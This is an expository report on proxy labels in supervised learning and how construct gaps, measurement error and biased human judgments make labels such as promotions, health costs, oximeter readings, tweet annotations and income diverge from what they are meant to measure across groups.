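# Construct gap and label bias: what proxy labels such as income and promotion measure

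## What a proxy label is and the three ways it can go wrong

A proxy label is a recorded value that stands in for a quality nobody recorded. The term is used in supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from past cases with recorded answers. Each case has features (for an employee, such as years of service, department and training courses) and a label, which is the value the program learns to predict from those features. Other fields call the label a dependent variable, an outcome or a rating. The finished program, or model, takes a new person's features and predicts that person's label.

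This procedure doesn't check what the label means. A model trained on past promotions predicts promotions, but the employer using it probably wants to know who would manage well, which personnel files don't record. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such a quality a construct, a term from the social sciences, and give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as examples. The target construct is the quality the decision-maker cares about. The recorded construct is whatever the people who made the label meant to record. A payroll file records income, so a model-builder who treats it as a measure of skill has substituted one construct for another, perhaps without noticing.

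People use proxies because machine-learning projects often reuse data collected for another purpose, and because many of the things they want to predict are too complicated to express as one number. For example, a college wants to know which applicants will succeed, but success has no agreed definition, so the college predicts grade averages.

Using a proxy label can be sensible, since it may be wrong about many individuals and still be more useful than having no label. Errors that fall unevenly on different groups are a different sort of problem, because a model trained on the labels learns the unevenness as if it were a fact about the people. Testing the model on cases held back from training, the usual check, will not catch this because the held-back labels contain the same errors.

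### Three sources of error

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, sort these uneven errors by where they come from.

A construct gap is a difference between what a label records and what the model-builder wants to measure. Grade averages, for example, leave out much of what people mean by success at college, and the omission may favour some groups. Careful record-keeping can't fix this, because the averages can be accurate and still be an incomplete definition of success.

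Label measurement bias arises when the definition is right but the instrument or procedure errs more for some groups than for others. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height, drawing on research by Toma and co-authors on dating websites. The definition of height is undisputed, but both men and women overstate their height in their profiles, and men do so more often and by more. A data set built from those profiles would show a larger height difference between the sexes than the real one.

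Human labeling bias occurs when labels are people's judgments and those judgments are skewed against a group. Disagreement alone doesn't prove bias. Members of a hiring committee can disagree about whether an applicant is qualified because they value different things. Li and colleagues cite a study by Otterbacher and co-authors in which people who scored higher on a sexism questionnaire were less likely to recognise and report gender bias in image search results, so their labels would have understated the bias. This report calls the error assessment bias, because the people whose judgments become labels are often managers, interviewers and reviewers who have never thought of themselves as labelers.

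The categories overlap, as Li and colleagues show with income and promotions used as proxies for job skill or potential. Neither is the same as skill, so there is a construct gap. Managers also decided on the raises and promotions, so these labels may also reflect assessment bias. Personnel psychologists use the older terms criterion deficiency and criterion contamination for related faults in measures of job performance.

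This report follows Li and colleagues in using "label bias" for all three, meaning any systematic mismatch between the target construct and the label that differs between groups. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term for any systematic error in measuring the outcome, whether or not it differs between groups. Their main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use it more narrowly. They assume that an agent who intends to be accurate, but may be biased against certain groups, has overwritten underlying unbiased labels. This is close to assessment bias alone, so a correction designed for it may not work on a construct gap.

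### Noise is a different problem

Labels can also be wrong at random, as when a clerk ticks the wrong box or a tired reviewer makes a mistake. These errors are label noise if they don't depend on a person's group.

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes bias as an average error, and the interview reproduces an equation from his book: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose a set of performance ratings runs 3 points low on average and scatters by 4 points around that average. Its mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Ratings that run 4 points low and scatter by 3 have the same mean squared error, so the two sets are equally good for someone who cares only about total error. Someone comparing groups has reason to prefer the first, because averaging the ratings of a thousand people nearly eliminates the scatter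 but leaves the bias unchanged. If only women's ratings are biased, the difference between men's and women's averages is wrong by the size of the bias, however many people are in the data.

Repeating a measurement therefore helps with noise but does little for bias. Jacobs and Wallach explain that the average of many measurements of a person's height converges on the true height only if the ruler is unbiased. Repetition can at least expose noise, as in the case they retell of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and nobody's teaching changes that much in a year. If the model had scored him 6 both times, it would have looked consistent but might have been just as wrong.

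With human judges the line is harder to draw. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a single judgment into three terms:

ε = β + ρ + σ

Here β depends on the case, because nearly everyone misjudges an ambiguous one. The term ρ depends on the judge and is stable over time, while σ depends on the occasion, such as whether the judge is tired or distracted. If a manager rates the same file again next month, σ will change but ρ will not. A manager who is harsh on everybody has a large ρ, but this is not bias against a group unless that manager happens to review mostly women. Representing harshness towards women in particular would require another term that depends on the combination of manager and employee. Adding more managers averages out their individual quirks but not a prejudice they share. Li and colleagues observe that the standard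 methods for combining several people's labels mostly assume kinds of noise that exclude shared prejudice.

Random errors can hide part of a difference between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 employees, with 400 promoted in one and 200 in the other, and a database randomly flips one entry in ten. The first group will show about 360 + 60 = 420 promotions and the second about 180 + 80 = 260, so the difference shrinks from 200 to 160. If both groups had 400 promotions, both would show about 420, so the errors would not be expected to create a difference.

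Computer scientists often use "noise" for both random error and systematic bias. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting labels, lists noise that affects every case with the same probability, noise whose probability depends on the true label, and noise whose probability also depends on the person's features. When the feature is membership of a protected group, the noise is called group-dependent. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses this kind of noise to model systematic bias. In this report, group-dependent noise counts as label bias.

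Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that if a proxy differs from the true label only by independent, additive noise, adding features to a model generally improves its predictions of the true label. If the error is systematic, adding features can make those predictions worse.

### The two steps behind a label

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish two models that people tend to conflate. A measurement model links a construct to something observable, and a measurement error model links that observable thing to its recorded value. Their simplest case is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Using recorded income (î) as a direct measure of status (s) assumes both that status equals actual income (s = i) and that recorded income equals actual income (î = i). Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

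The first failure occurs when the proxy differs from what it stands for. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests, even if the tax office records that income exactly. The second occurs when the proxy itself is measured wrongly, as Human Rights Watch reported of Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window, so a monthly salary of £1,000 paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could look like £2,000 for one month's work, and the claimant's benefit fell accordingly. Income was the right thing to measure, but the procedure produced the wrong figure.

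For labels that take one of a few values, probabilities can replace the equations. Let T be the target construct, C the recorded construct, L the label and G the group. Then

P(L | T, G) = Σ_C P(L | C, T, G) × P(C | T, G)

The left side is the probability that a person gets a given label, given their group and whether they have the target quality. The right side sums over the possible values of C. This is the law of total probability, so it holds however the workplace operates.

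The second factor, P(C | T, G), contains the construct gap, which arises between what one wants to know and what somebody set out to record. The first factor, P(L | C, T, G), contains assessment bias and recording error, which arise between what somebody set out to record and the entry on file. The first factor also includes T because the people who assign labels may see more than C. For example, a manager who is supposed to promote people based on sales may still favour an employee who is good at coaching colleagues.

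A construct gap does not always create label bias. If C is a poor guide to T, but equally poor for men and women, the label only becomes less accurate. Label bias requires the left side to depend on G, which can happen through either factor or both. Guerdan and co-authors have since developed a fuller causal framework for proxy labels.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 men and 1,000 women in its sales force, and 300 in each group would manage a team well. The numbers are invented, and a real company would not know who those 300 are. The company's policy is to promote people with a strong sales record. Selling and managing are different skills, so in each group only 210 of the 300 have such a record, and so do 210 of the other 700. Managers promote every man with a strong record but only seven in ten of the women with one.

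| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would manage well | 300 | 300 |
| of these, strong sales record | 210 | 210 |
| of these, promoted | 210 | 147 |
| Would not manage well | 700 | 700 |
| of these, strong sales record | 210 | 210 |
| of these, promoted | 210 | 147 |
| All promotions | 420 | 294 |

The formula's first factor, the chance of promotion for someone with a strong record, is 1 for a man and 0.7 for a woman. This difference is the assessment bias. The second factor, the chance of a strong record, is 0.7 for people who would manage well and 0.3 for the rest. This is the construct gap, and it is the same for men and women. Multiplying the two factors gives the share of each group that the company promotes. Among people who would manage well, that share is the label's true positive rate, which is 70% for men and 49% for women. Among those who would not, it is the false positive rate,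 which is 30% for men and 21% for women.

Most people would call these labels biased. The formal definition in the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues does not have that result. With Y\* for the label one would ideally have and Ỹ for the observed one, they define label bias by the condition

P(Y\* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y\* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀)

so that there is label bias when label and target agree more often in one group than in the other. For the men, the label is right in 210 promotions and 490 non-promotions. For the women it is right in 147 promotions and 553 non-promotions. Both come to 700 out of 1,000, and on this test there is no label bias.

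The tie occurs because the prejudice added as many errors as it prevented. Managers turned away 126 women with strong records, of whom 63 would have managed well and 63 would not. The effects cancel out whenever exactly half of the people with strong records would manage well. If 500 in each group had managerial ability and everything else stayed the same, agreement would be 70% for men and 64% for women, and the bias would show up under the definition.

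Raw agreement can also mislead by differing between groups when the label's error rates are the same in each. For example, a label might correctly mark 70% of the people with the target quality and wrongly mark 10% of those without it in every group. In a group of 1,000 where 300 have the quality, the label is right 210 + 630 = 840 times. In a group of 1,000 where 500 have it, the label is right 350 + 450 = 800 times. Agreement is 84% in the first group and 80% in the second, although group membership has no effect on how anyone is labeled.

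The later wording deals with both difficulties. In Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true label and on the group, and there are two error rates to compare:

π₀,g = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y\* = 1, g) and π₁,g = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y\* = 0, g)

Label bias is a difference between groups in either or both rates. At the sales company, the first rate is 30% for men and 51% for women, and the second is 30% for men and 21% for women. The 2022 paper's verbal definition already included cases where "the relationship underlying the mismatch differs across groups", as it does here because the women's errors have a different pattern from the men's, though the paper's equation was less precise. The 2025 wording is better to work with, so "label bias" has that meaning from here on.

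Some other obvious checks do no better with this company. An auditor who followed the promoted employees would find no difference between men and women, because half of each group manage well (210 of 420 men and 147 of 294 women). Comparing promotion rates does show a gap. Women's rate is 70% of men's, below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination in selection. But the comparison doesn't measure who would manage well, and a real difference in T could equally produce a low ratio.

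### The same table from a different cause

A second company makes the same promotions for a different reason. Its managers are fair and promote everyone with a strong record, but the accounts of big customers had earlier gone mostly to men. Only 147 of the 300 women who would manage well, and 147 of the other 700, got accounts that could produce a strong record. The company again promotes 294 women, and women's true and false positive rates are again 49% and 21%.

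In the formula, women's chance of a strong record is now 0.49 and 0.21 in the two classes instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and their chance of promotion given a strong record has risen from 0.7 to 1, so the products are the same. A third company could combine the two causes. If 175 women in each class had a strong record and managers promoted 84% of them, 147 women in each class would again be promoted.

Li and colleagues warn that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because it depends on which construct one has in mind. The sales company example shows a further limit. Even an analyst who knew which employees would manage well, and so could measure both error rates exactly, could not tell biased managers from biased accounts from T, L and G alone. The analyst would also need C, which shows that 420 men and 420 women have strong records in the first company, compared with 420 men and 294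 women in the second.

An employer who suspects that managers promote people unfairly might train a model on sales records instead of promotions. In the first company, this removes the difference between men and women, although the model still selects good sellers rather than good managers. In the second, it changes nothing, because the inequality is in the sales records themselves.

Whether the second company has a construct gap or label measurement bias depends on what its promotions were meant to reward. If they were meant to reward sales, the records are accurate and the problem is a construct gap between sales and managing. If they were meant to reward selling ability, the sales record is an instrument for measuring that ability, and it has label measurement bias because it understates the ability of people with poor accounts. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper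 on how to evaluate generative AI, distinguishes the background concept, a loose set of meanings, from the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition, and both of these from the instrument and the measurements it yields. People can then argue separately about whether the definition is the one they want and whether the instrument fits it. Many companies have never written down what a promotion is meant to reward, so for them the boundary between the two errors will stay somewhat arbitrary.

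Unequal accounts can also cause harm that the formula does not capture. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) use hiring to distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities they have developed by the time they are considered for a job, and the record the employer sees. They use "measurement bias" for distortion between ability and record, and "life's bias" for inequality that arises between potential and ability through schooling, family connections or the chances a person has had. Women who spend ten years on small accounts may miss the experience they need to become good managers. If so, fewer than 300 of them would manage well, and T itself has changed. Because the formula takes T as given, a label that accurately tracked the reduced ability would contain no label bias. Whether the company should aim for equal promotion rates anyway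 is a moral question, and Hertweck and colleagues argue, with two counterexamples, that showing the earlier inequality to be unjust does not by itself settle it.

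## Health costs, oximeter readings and tweet annotations: one main error each

Most employment labels contain several errors that are hard to separate, as the sales companies showed. Three labels from outside employment are simpler because each has one main error. Health care costs have a construct gap, pulse oximeter readings have label measurement bias, and annotations of offensive tweets have assessment bias.

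### Health care costs

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, at a large academic hospital. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so the target construct was health need. Insurance claims don't record need, and the developer instead trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's claims. The algorithm did not use race.

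The researchers had scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as white, all of them insured. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

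To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated removing this difference by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so 46.5% measures the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

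The usual checks would have missed this. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, but their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of conditions. An auditor who didn't account for health might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they had higher average costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and made up 19.2% of the people enrolled in the programme but only 11.9% of the sample.

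Accurate cost data did not help because the $1,801 difference in spending was real. Insurers and hospitals keep careful records of claims, since money depends on them. In the notation used for the sales company, T is need, C is spending and L is recorded spending. L matches C almost perfectly, so nearly all the bias is in P(C | T, G), the relation between need and spending in each group. Better records would only have helped the algorithm learn the difference more exactly. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

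They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
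|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all were of some use for predicting the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, though someone comparing only predictive performance might have thought the choice unimportant.

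Obermeyer and colleagues call this label choice bias. They test for it by asking whether models trained on two different labels put the same share of Black patients into high-risk groups of similar size. The test compares two labels, whereas label bias is a mismatch between a label and its target. The test is therefore easy to run, since nobody has to know the patients' true needs, but it can't establish which label is better. That depends on what the programme is for. If its only purpose were to enrol the patients who will cost most, total cost would be the right label and there would be no construct gap. The researchers reply that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, which favours using avoidable costs or a measure of health as the label.

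The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the features and training method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This shows how much of the disparity came from the label, although some of the improvement was close to guaranteed because the new label included health and success was measured by counting health conditions.

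The programme prompted doctors to consider enrolling any patient who scored above the 55th percentile. They could use their own knowledge of the patient, but they corrected little of the bias. If enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with the actual 19.2%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

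### Pulse oximeter readings

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates what share of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines two wavelengths of light through the tissue and calculates this share from how much of each the blood absorbs. Doctors agree on what the device should measure, and they can check its readings against a sample of arterial blood. Li and colleagues use the oximeter as their example of label measurement bias. If engineers train a model to predict oxygen levels in order to adjust a ventilator, the oximeter's readings become the labels, and the model learns any error that depends on skin colour.

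Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sjoding and co-authors, who compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan Hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% for 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In older data from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. In both datasets, oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients.

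These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, which depends partly on how common low oxygen is in each group. Label bias is defined by a related error rate, the share of low oxygen levels that the device misses. The 2020 study also used race as a proxy for skin colour.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) later addressed both points in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They studied 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and measured their skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light. They tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had given people with covid for home use. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged, depending on the model, from 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for those with lighter skin. False alarms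 were less common with darker skin. Women's promotions at the sales company showed the same pattern, with fewer correct positives and fewer false ones.

On average, the readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin. A small shift matters when people turn a measurement into a yes-or-no label, because many patients may be close to the cut-off. Martin and colleagues found that neither the average error nor the overall accuracy measure used in manufacturing standards adequately reflected the difference in missed cases. A company that checks its labels only by average error could therefore overlook a serious bias in the categories it makes from them.

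The size of the error also depends on the device. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, a comparison of 34 oximeters, found that 11 erred further upward for people with dark skin than for those with light skin. In tests with 24 participants, 28 of the 34 met the 2017 international accuracy standard, so at least five of the 11 met it despite this fault. In January 2025 the FDA, the American regulator, published draft recommendations for testing, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, partly because of concern about skin pigmentation.

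The oximeter is the clearest of the three cases, because the device produces a reading without anyone judging the patient, and nobody disputes what the reading should be. People did decide how to design the oximeters and whom to test them on, and those decisions may explain why the devices work less well on dark skin. The main doubt is how far the error rates apply to other people, such as those using an oximeter at home, because both hospital studies relied on patients who were having arterial blood tests, most of them very ill.

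### Annotations of offensive tweets

To detect abusive posts automatically, companies and researchers often train a model on posts that paid workers have labeled. In many projects the workers see only the text. This is a problem for African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans, because some words that are insults from an outsider are harmless between its speakers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a detection tool made by a Google sister company and trained on workers' labels. The tool scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and the dialect version, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%.

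The researchers examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used software to estimate from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. In the smaller collection, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, it had a correlation of 0.35 with the label "abusive". (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.)

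A correlation alone doesn't prove that the workers were biased. The compilers of the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech, so the tweets they found in each dialect may not have been typical of that dialect. Sap and colleagues also assume that tweets are equally toxic across dialects, on average. They acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity.

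Their best-known figures concern a model trained on the smaller collection. Among tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, the model marked as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. These rates measure the model's errors against the workers' labels, not the workers' errors. If the workers also marked harmless tweets as offensive, the 46.3% doesn't include those mistakes, because the calculation treats the labels as correct. The model was a small neural network that predates today's large language models, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

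The better evidence about the labels comes from an experiment in which Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 1,351 tweets drawn from both collections. One group got no extra information. A second saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. All the workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

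| Question | No extra information | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Since all three sets of workers saw the same tweets, the drop from 42.5% to 30.1% must come from how they judged them. Only the race instructions made a statistically significant difference to the workers' own reactions. The experiment is strong evidence that workers labeled this dialect more harshly without context than they would have with it. It doesn't establish that 30.1% is the right figure. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues point out that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

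The tweet annotations also have a construct problem. Among workers with no extra information, changing the question from "offensive to anyone" to "offensive to you" lowered the share of "yes" answers by 15.6 percentage points. Telling workers to consider the author's race lowered it by 12.4 points on the first question and 8.9 on the second. The choice of question, which is a choice of construct, therefore mattered at least as much as the information about the author. The race instructions may also have changed the construct, from whether a tweet is offensive to whether it is offensive coming from a particular speaker.

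Some of the workers' disagreement may therefore not be error, because two workers can give different answers about whether a tweet offends them and both be right. Jacobs and Wallach similarly treat disagreements over the meaning of fairness, another contested idea, as disagreements about values. Hiring more annotators doesn't settle such disagreements, because a majority vote only selects the meaning that most of the annotators prefer.

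In a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues, the change in a model's accuracy gap between dialects depended on which labels they treated as correct. They took 1,471 tweets from the smaller collection, for which other researchers had obtained about ten new labels each, and kept for each tweet the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between dialects. As the model acquired more of these labels, the gap seemed to shrink when they measured it with the same labels, but it grew when they measured it with the collection's original labels. Sap and colleagues had found the correlation of 0.42 in those original labels. Li and colleagues defend using them as the standard because the original workers had instructions to consider context and not just particular words. Even so, they measured the gap against another set of human judgments, which may share some of the same bias.

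### Decisions that affect a record and judgments that become one

People's decisions affect almost every medical bill, though health costs may look free of human judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues describe two reasons why Black patients' care costs less at the same level of health. The first is access. Even insured patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child to see a doctor. The second is the relationship between patients and the health system. Some doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they can tolerate, and some Black patients distrust doctors, for good historical reasons. In one trial that the paper cites, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

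Prejudice may thus account for part of the $1,801 difference, but that part would not be assessment bias, because the prejudice acts before the label is recorded. A doctor who fails to refer a patient to a specialist changes what care the patient gets, and the insurer then records the cost of that care correctly. By contrast, a worker who marks a tweet as offensive produces the label directly and leaves the tweet unchanged.

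One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a fairer judge, given the same evidence, would change the label. A fairer annotator could reread the tweet and label it differently, which is roughly what Sap and colleagues arranged. But if no doctor ordered an operation, its cost is correctly recorded as zero, and a fairer accountant would have nothing to correct. The first two sales companies differed in the same way, since one had unequal accounts that came from upstream decisions and the other had unfair promotions, which were biased labels.

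Calling the cost label a construct gap therefore identifies where the error entered, but doesn't clear anyone of prejudice. Replacing the label doesn't remove human judgment either, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, which doctors can make only for patients they see. In the hospital's data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the count understates their need, and the true disparity was larger than the one the researchers found. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients whose doctors order the tests. A later reanalysis of the health data treated health as a latent variable, which analysts infer from several imperfect measures.

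The same decision can cause label bias or a construct gap, depending on which label a model-builder chooses. When a manager unfairly denies a woman a promotion, that judgment is itself the label in a data set of promotions. In a data set of incomes, the label is her resulting lower salary, which the payroll office records correctly.

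## Income as a label for skill or contribution

The best-known income label in research on fair machine learning comes from the Adult data set. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of the data that fairness researchers use, Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a resource for comparing learning algorithms on socially relevant data. It describes 48,842 people who answered the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. Each person has 14 features, such as age, sex, race and education, and a label for whether their income was above $50,000.

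In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the Adult dataset. The earliest they knew of, from 2009, used it partly because it includes attributes such as sex and race. Two major fairness software packages later included the dataset as a standard example.

*Retiring Adult* objects mainly to the $50,000 cut-off. Median income in the United States was then about $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right about 89% of the time for women. A logistic regression, a simple standard model, was right for 92.7% of the women in Adult and 85% of people overall, but its accuracy for women came mostly from how few of them earned that much.

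Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey with everyone's actual income, then moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. Methods that make a model mark equal shares of men and women as high earners reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. Anyone who tested such a method only on Adult, which uses the $50,000 cut-off, would have underestimated the accuracy loss at a cut-off closer to ordinary incomes. Their replacement dataset, ACSIncome, has 1.66 million people from a larger 2018 survey. It keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that researchers can swap it in for Adult, but they also offer others.

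ACSIncome also keeps income as the label, which is fine for many purposes. A government forecasting tax revenue wants to know people's incomes, so Adult's label has no construct gap for that use. A gap appears when someone reads a prediction of high income as a prediction of skill, contribution, or what a person deserves to earn.

### What goes into a recorded income

Leaving aside income from sources other than work, a recorded income is the product of four quantities: the hours a person works, the value of what they produce in an hour, their pay per unit of that value, and the ratio of the income on file to the income they really had. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

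log(recorded income) = log(hours) + log(output per hour) + log(pay ÷ output) + log(recorded ÷ actual)

and the difference between two groups' average log incomes is exactly the sum of their differences in the four terms. Which of these differences count as errors depends on the target construct.

| Part of income | If the target is skill | If the target is contribution to the employer |
|---|---|---|
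| Hours | Construct gap | Belongs to the target |
| Output per hour | Construct gap where output depends on the job or equipment | Belongs to the target |
| Pay relative to output | Construct gap, sometimes assessment bias | Construct gap, sometimes assessment bias |
| Recorded relative to actual income | Label measurement bias if it differs by group | Label measurement bias if it differs by group |

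Annual income depends heavily on hours worked. Someone who earns $26 an hour makes $52,000 in a year of 2,000 hours and $41,600 in a year of 1,600, so two equally skilled people can fall on opposite sides of the Adult dataset's $50,000 threshold. *Motherhood and the Gender Productivity Gap* (Gallen, 2023) reproduces US estimates by the economist Claudia Goldin for 2009 to 2011. Women earned about 27% less than men of the same age and race, but about 18% less after adjusting for hours and weeks worked. Adjusting for education as well widened the gap to about 22%, and adding occupation narrowed it to about 17%.

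If "contribution" means contribution to society, not just to an employer, hours are a problem for that target too. Li and colleagues point out that Adult's labels are affected by unpaid domestic work, which earns the person who does it no income.

Most arguments about fair pay concern pay relative to output. Two people who produce the same amount can earn different sums because one has a more generous employer, bargains harder, or has no other job options. Some people also accept lower pay for a job with other advantages, such as predictable shifts. *The Gender Pay Gap* (Morchio and Moser, 2025) found a large gender pay gap in Brazil because women worked at lower-paying employers, and its economic model attributes half of the gap to such trade-offs. If the model is right, much of the income difference there reflects what people wanted from a job, or had to settle for, and is weak evidence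 of their abilities. These differences are all part of the construct gap, because they can exist even when payroll figures are accurate.

A raise used as a label is open to assessment bias, just as a promotion is, because it depends on a manager's judgment. But a year's income also depends on hours, occupation and past salary, so any prejudice in that judgment is only one part of a much wider construct gap.

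### Whether women's lower pay reflects lower output

Few employers record what each person produces, so economists estimate the relative productivity of groups of workers by comparing firms. Suppose two firms have the same equipment and 100 similar workers each, but one employs only men and the other employs 50 men and 50 women. If a woman produces β times as much as a similar man, the second firm's workforce is equivalent to 50 + 50β men. If β is 0.92, the second firm should produce only as much as a firm with 96 men. Economists find the value of β that best fits the output of thousands of firms, then compare it with women's pay as a fraction of similar men's. If employers paid everyone in proportion to output, the two numbers would be equal.

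*Wages, Productivity, and Worker Characteristics* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1999) compared workers' pay with their output in American manufacturing plants, using records that linked workers to their employers. Workers over 35 earned more than younger ones and also seemed to produce more. Women earned less than men, but for the most part they did not produce correspondingly less. According to Gallen, sex was the only characteristic in the study for which differences in pay did not match differences in output. The characteristics included race, so the study found no sign that these plants underpaid Black workers for what they produced. The method could not show whether Black workers had got the jobs their skills justified.

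Gallen applied a version of the method to Danish firms in the 2000s. Registers record each person's age, education, experience, occupation and children, and tax and accounting records give each firm's output. Comparing men and women with similar recorded characteristics, Gallen found that women earned 12% less and produced 8% less. So about two-thirds of this pay gap corresponded to a difference in output.

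The average combines two groups with very different results, mothers and childless women. In Gallen's baseline estimates, mothers produce 81% as much as men and childless women produce 123% as much. Across the six industries studied, mothers were paid 81% to 85% as much as men, which is close to their relative output. Childless women were paid 79% to 93% as much as men, far below their relative output. The 123% is hard to take literally, but in every industry childless women produced at least as much as men and earned less. The industry estimates of their output ranged from 104% of men's in manufacturing to 123% in hotels and restaurants.

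Underpayment was greatest for women who were about to have children, while those who would never have any showed no gap. Perhaps employers pay women less in case they have children, because pay is hard to cut after a birth. Gallen also suggests that women who expect to have a child soon may be reluctant to ask for a raise. If employers are anticipating motherhood, a childless woman's income partly reflects their guess about whether she will have children, and a model trained on income as a measure of her present work would include that guess in its estimate.

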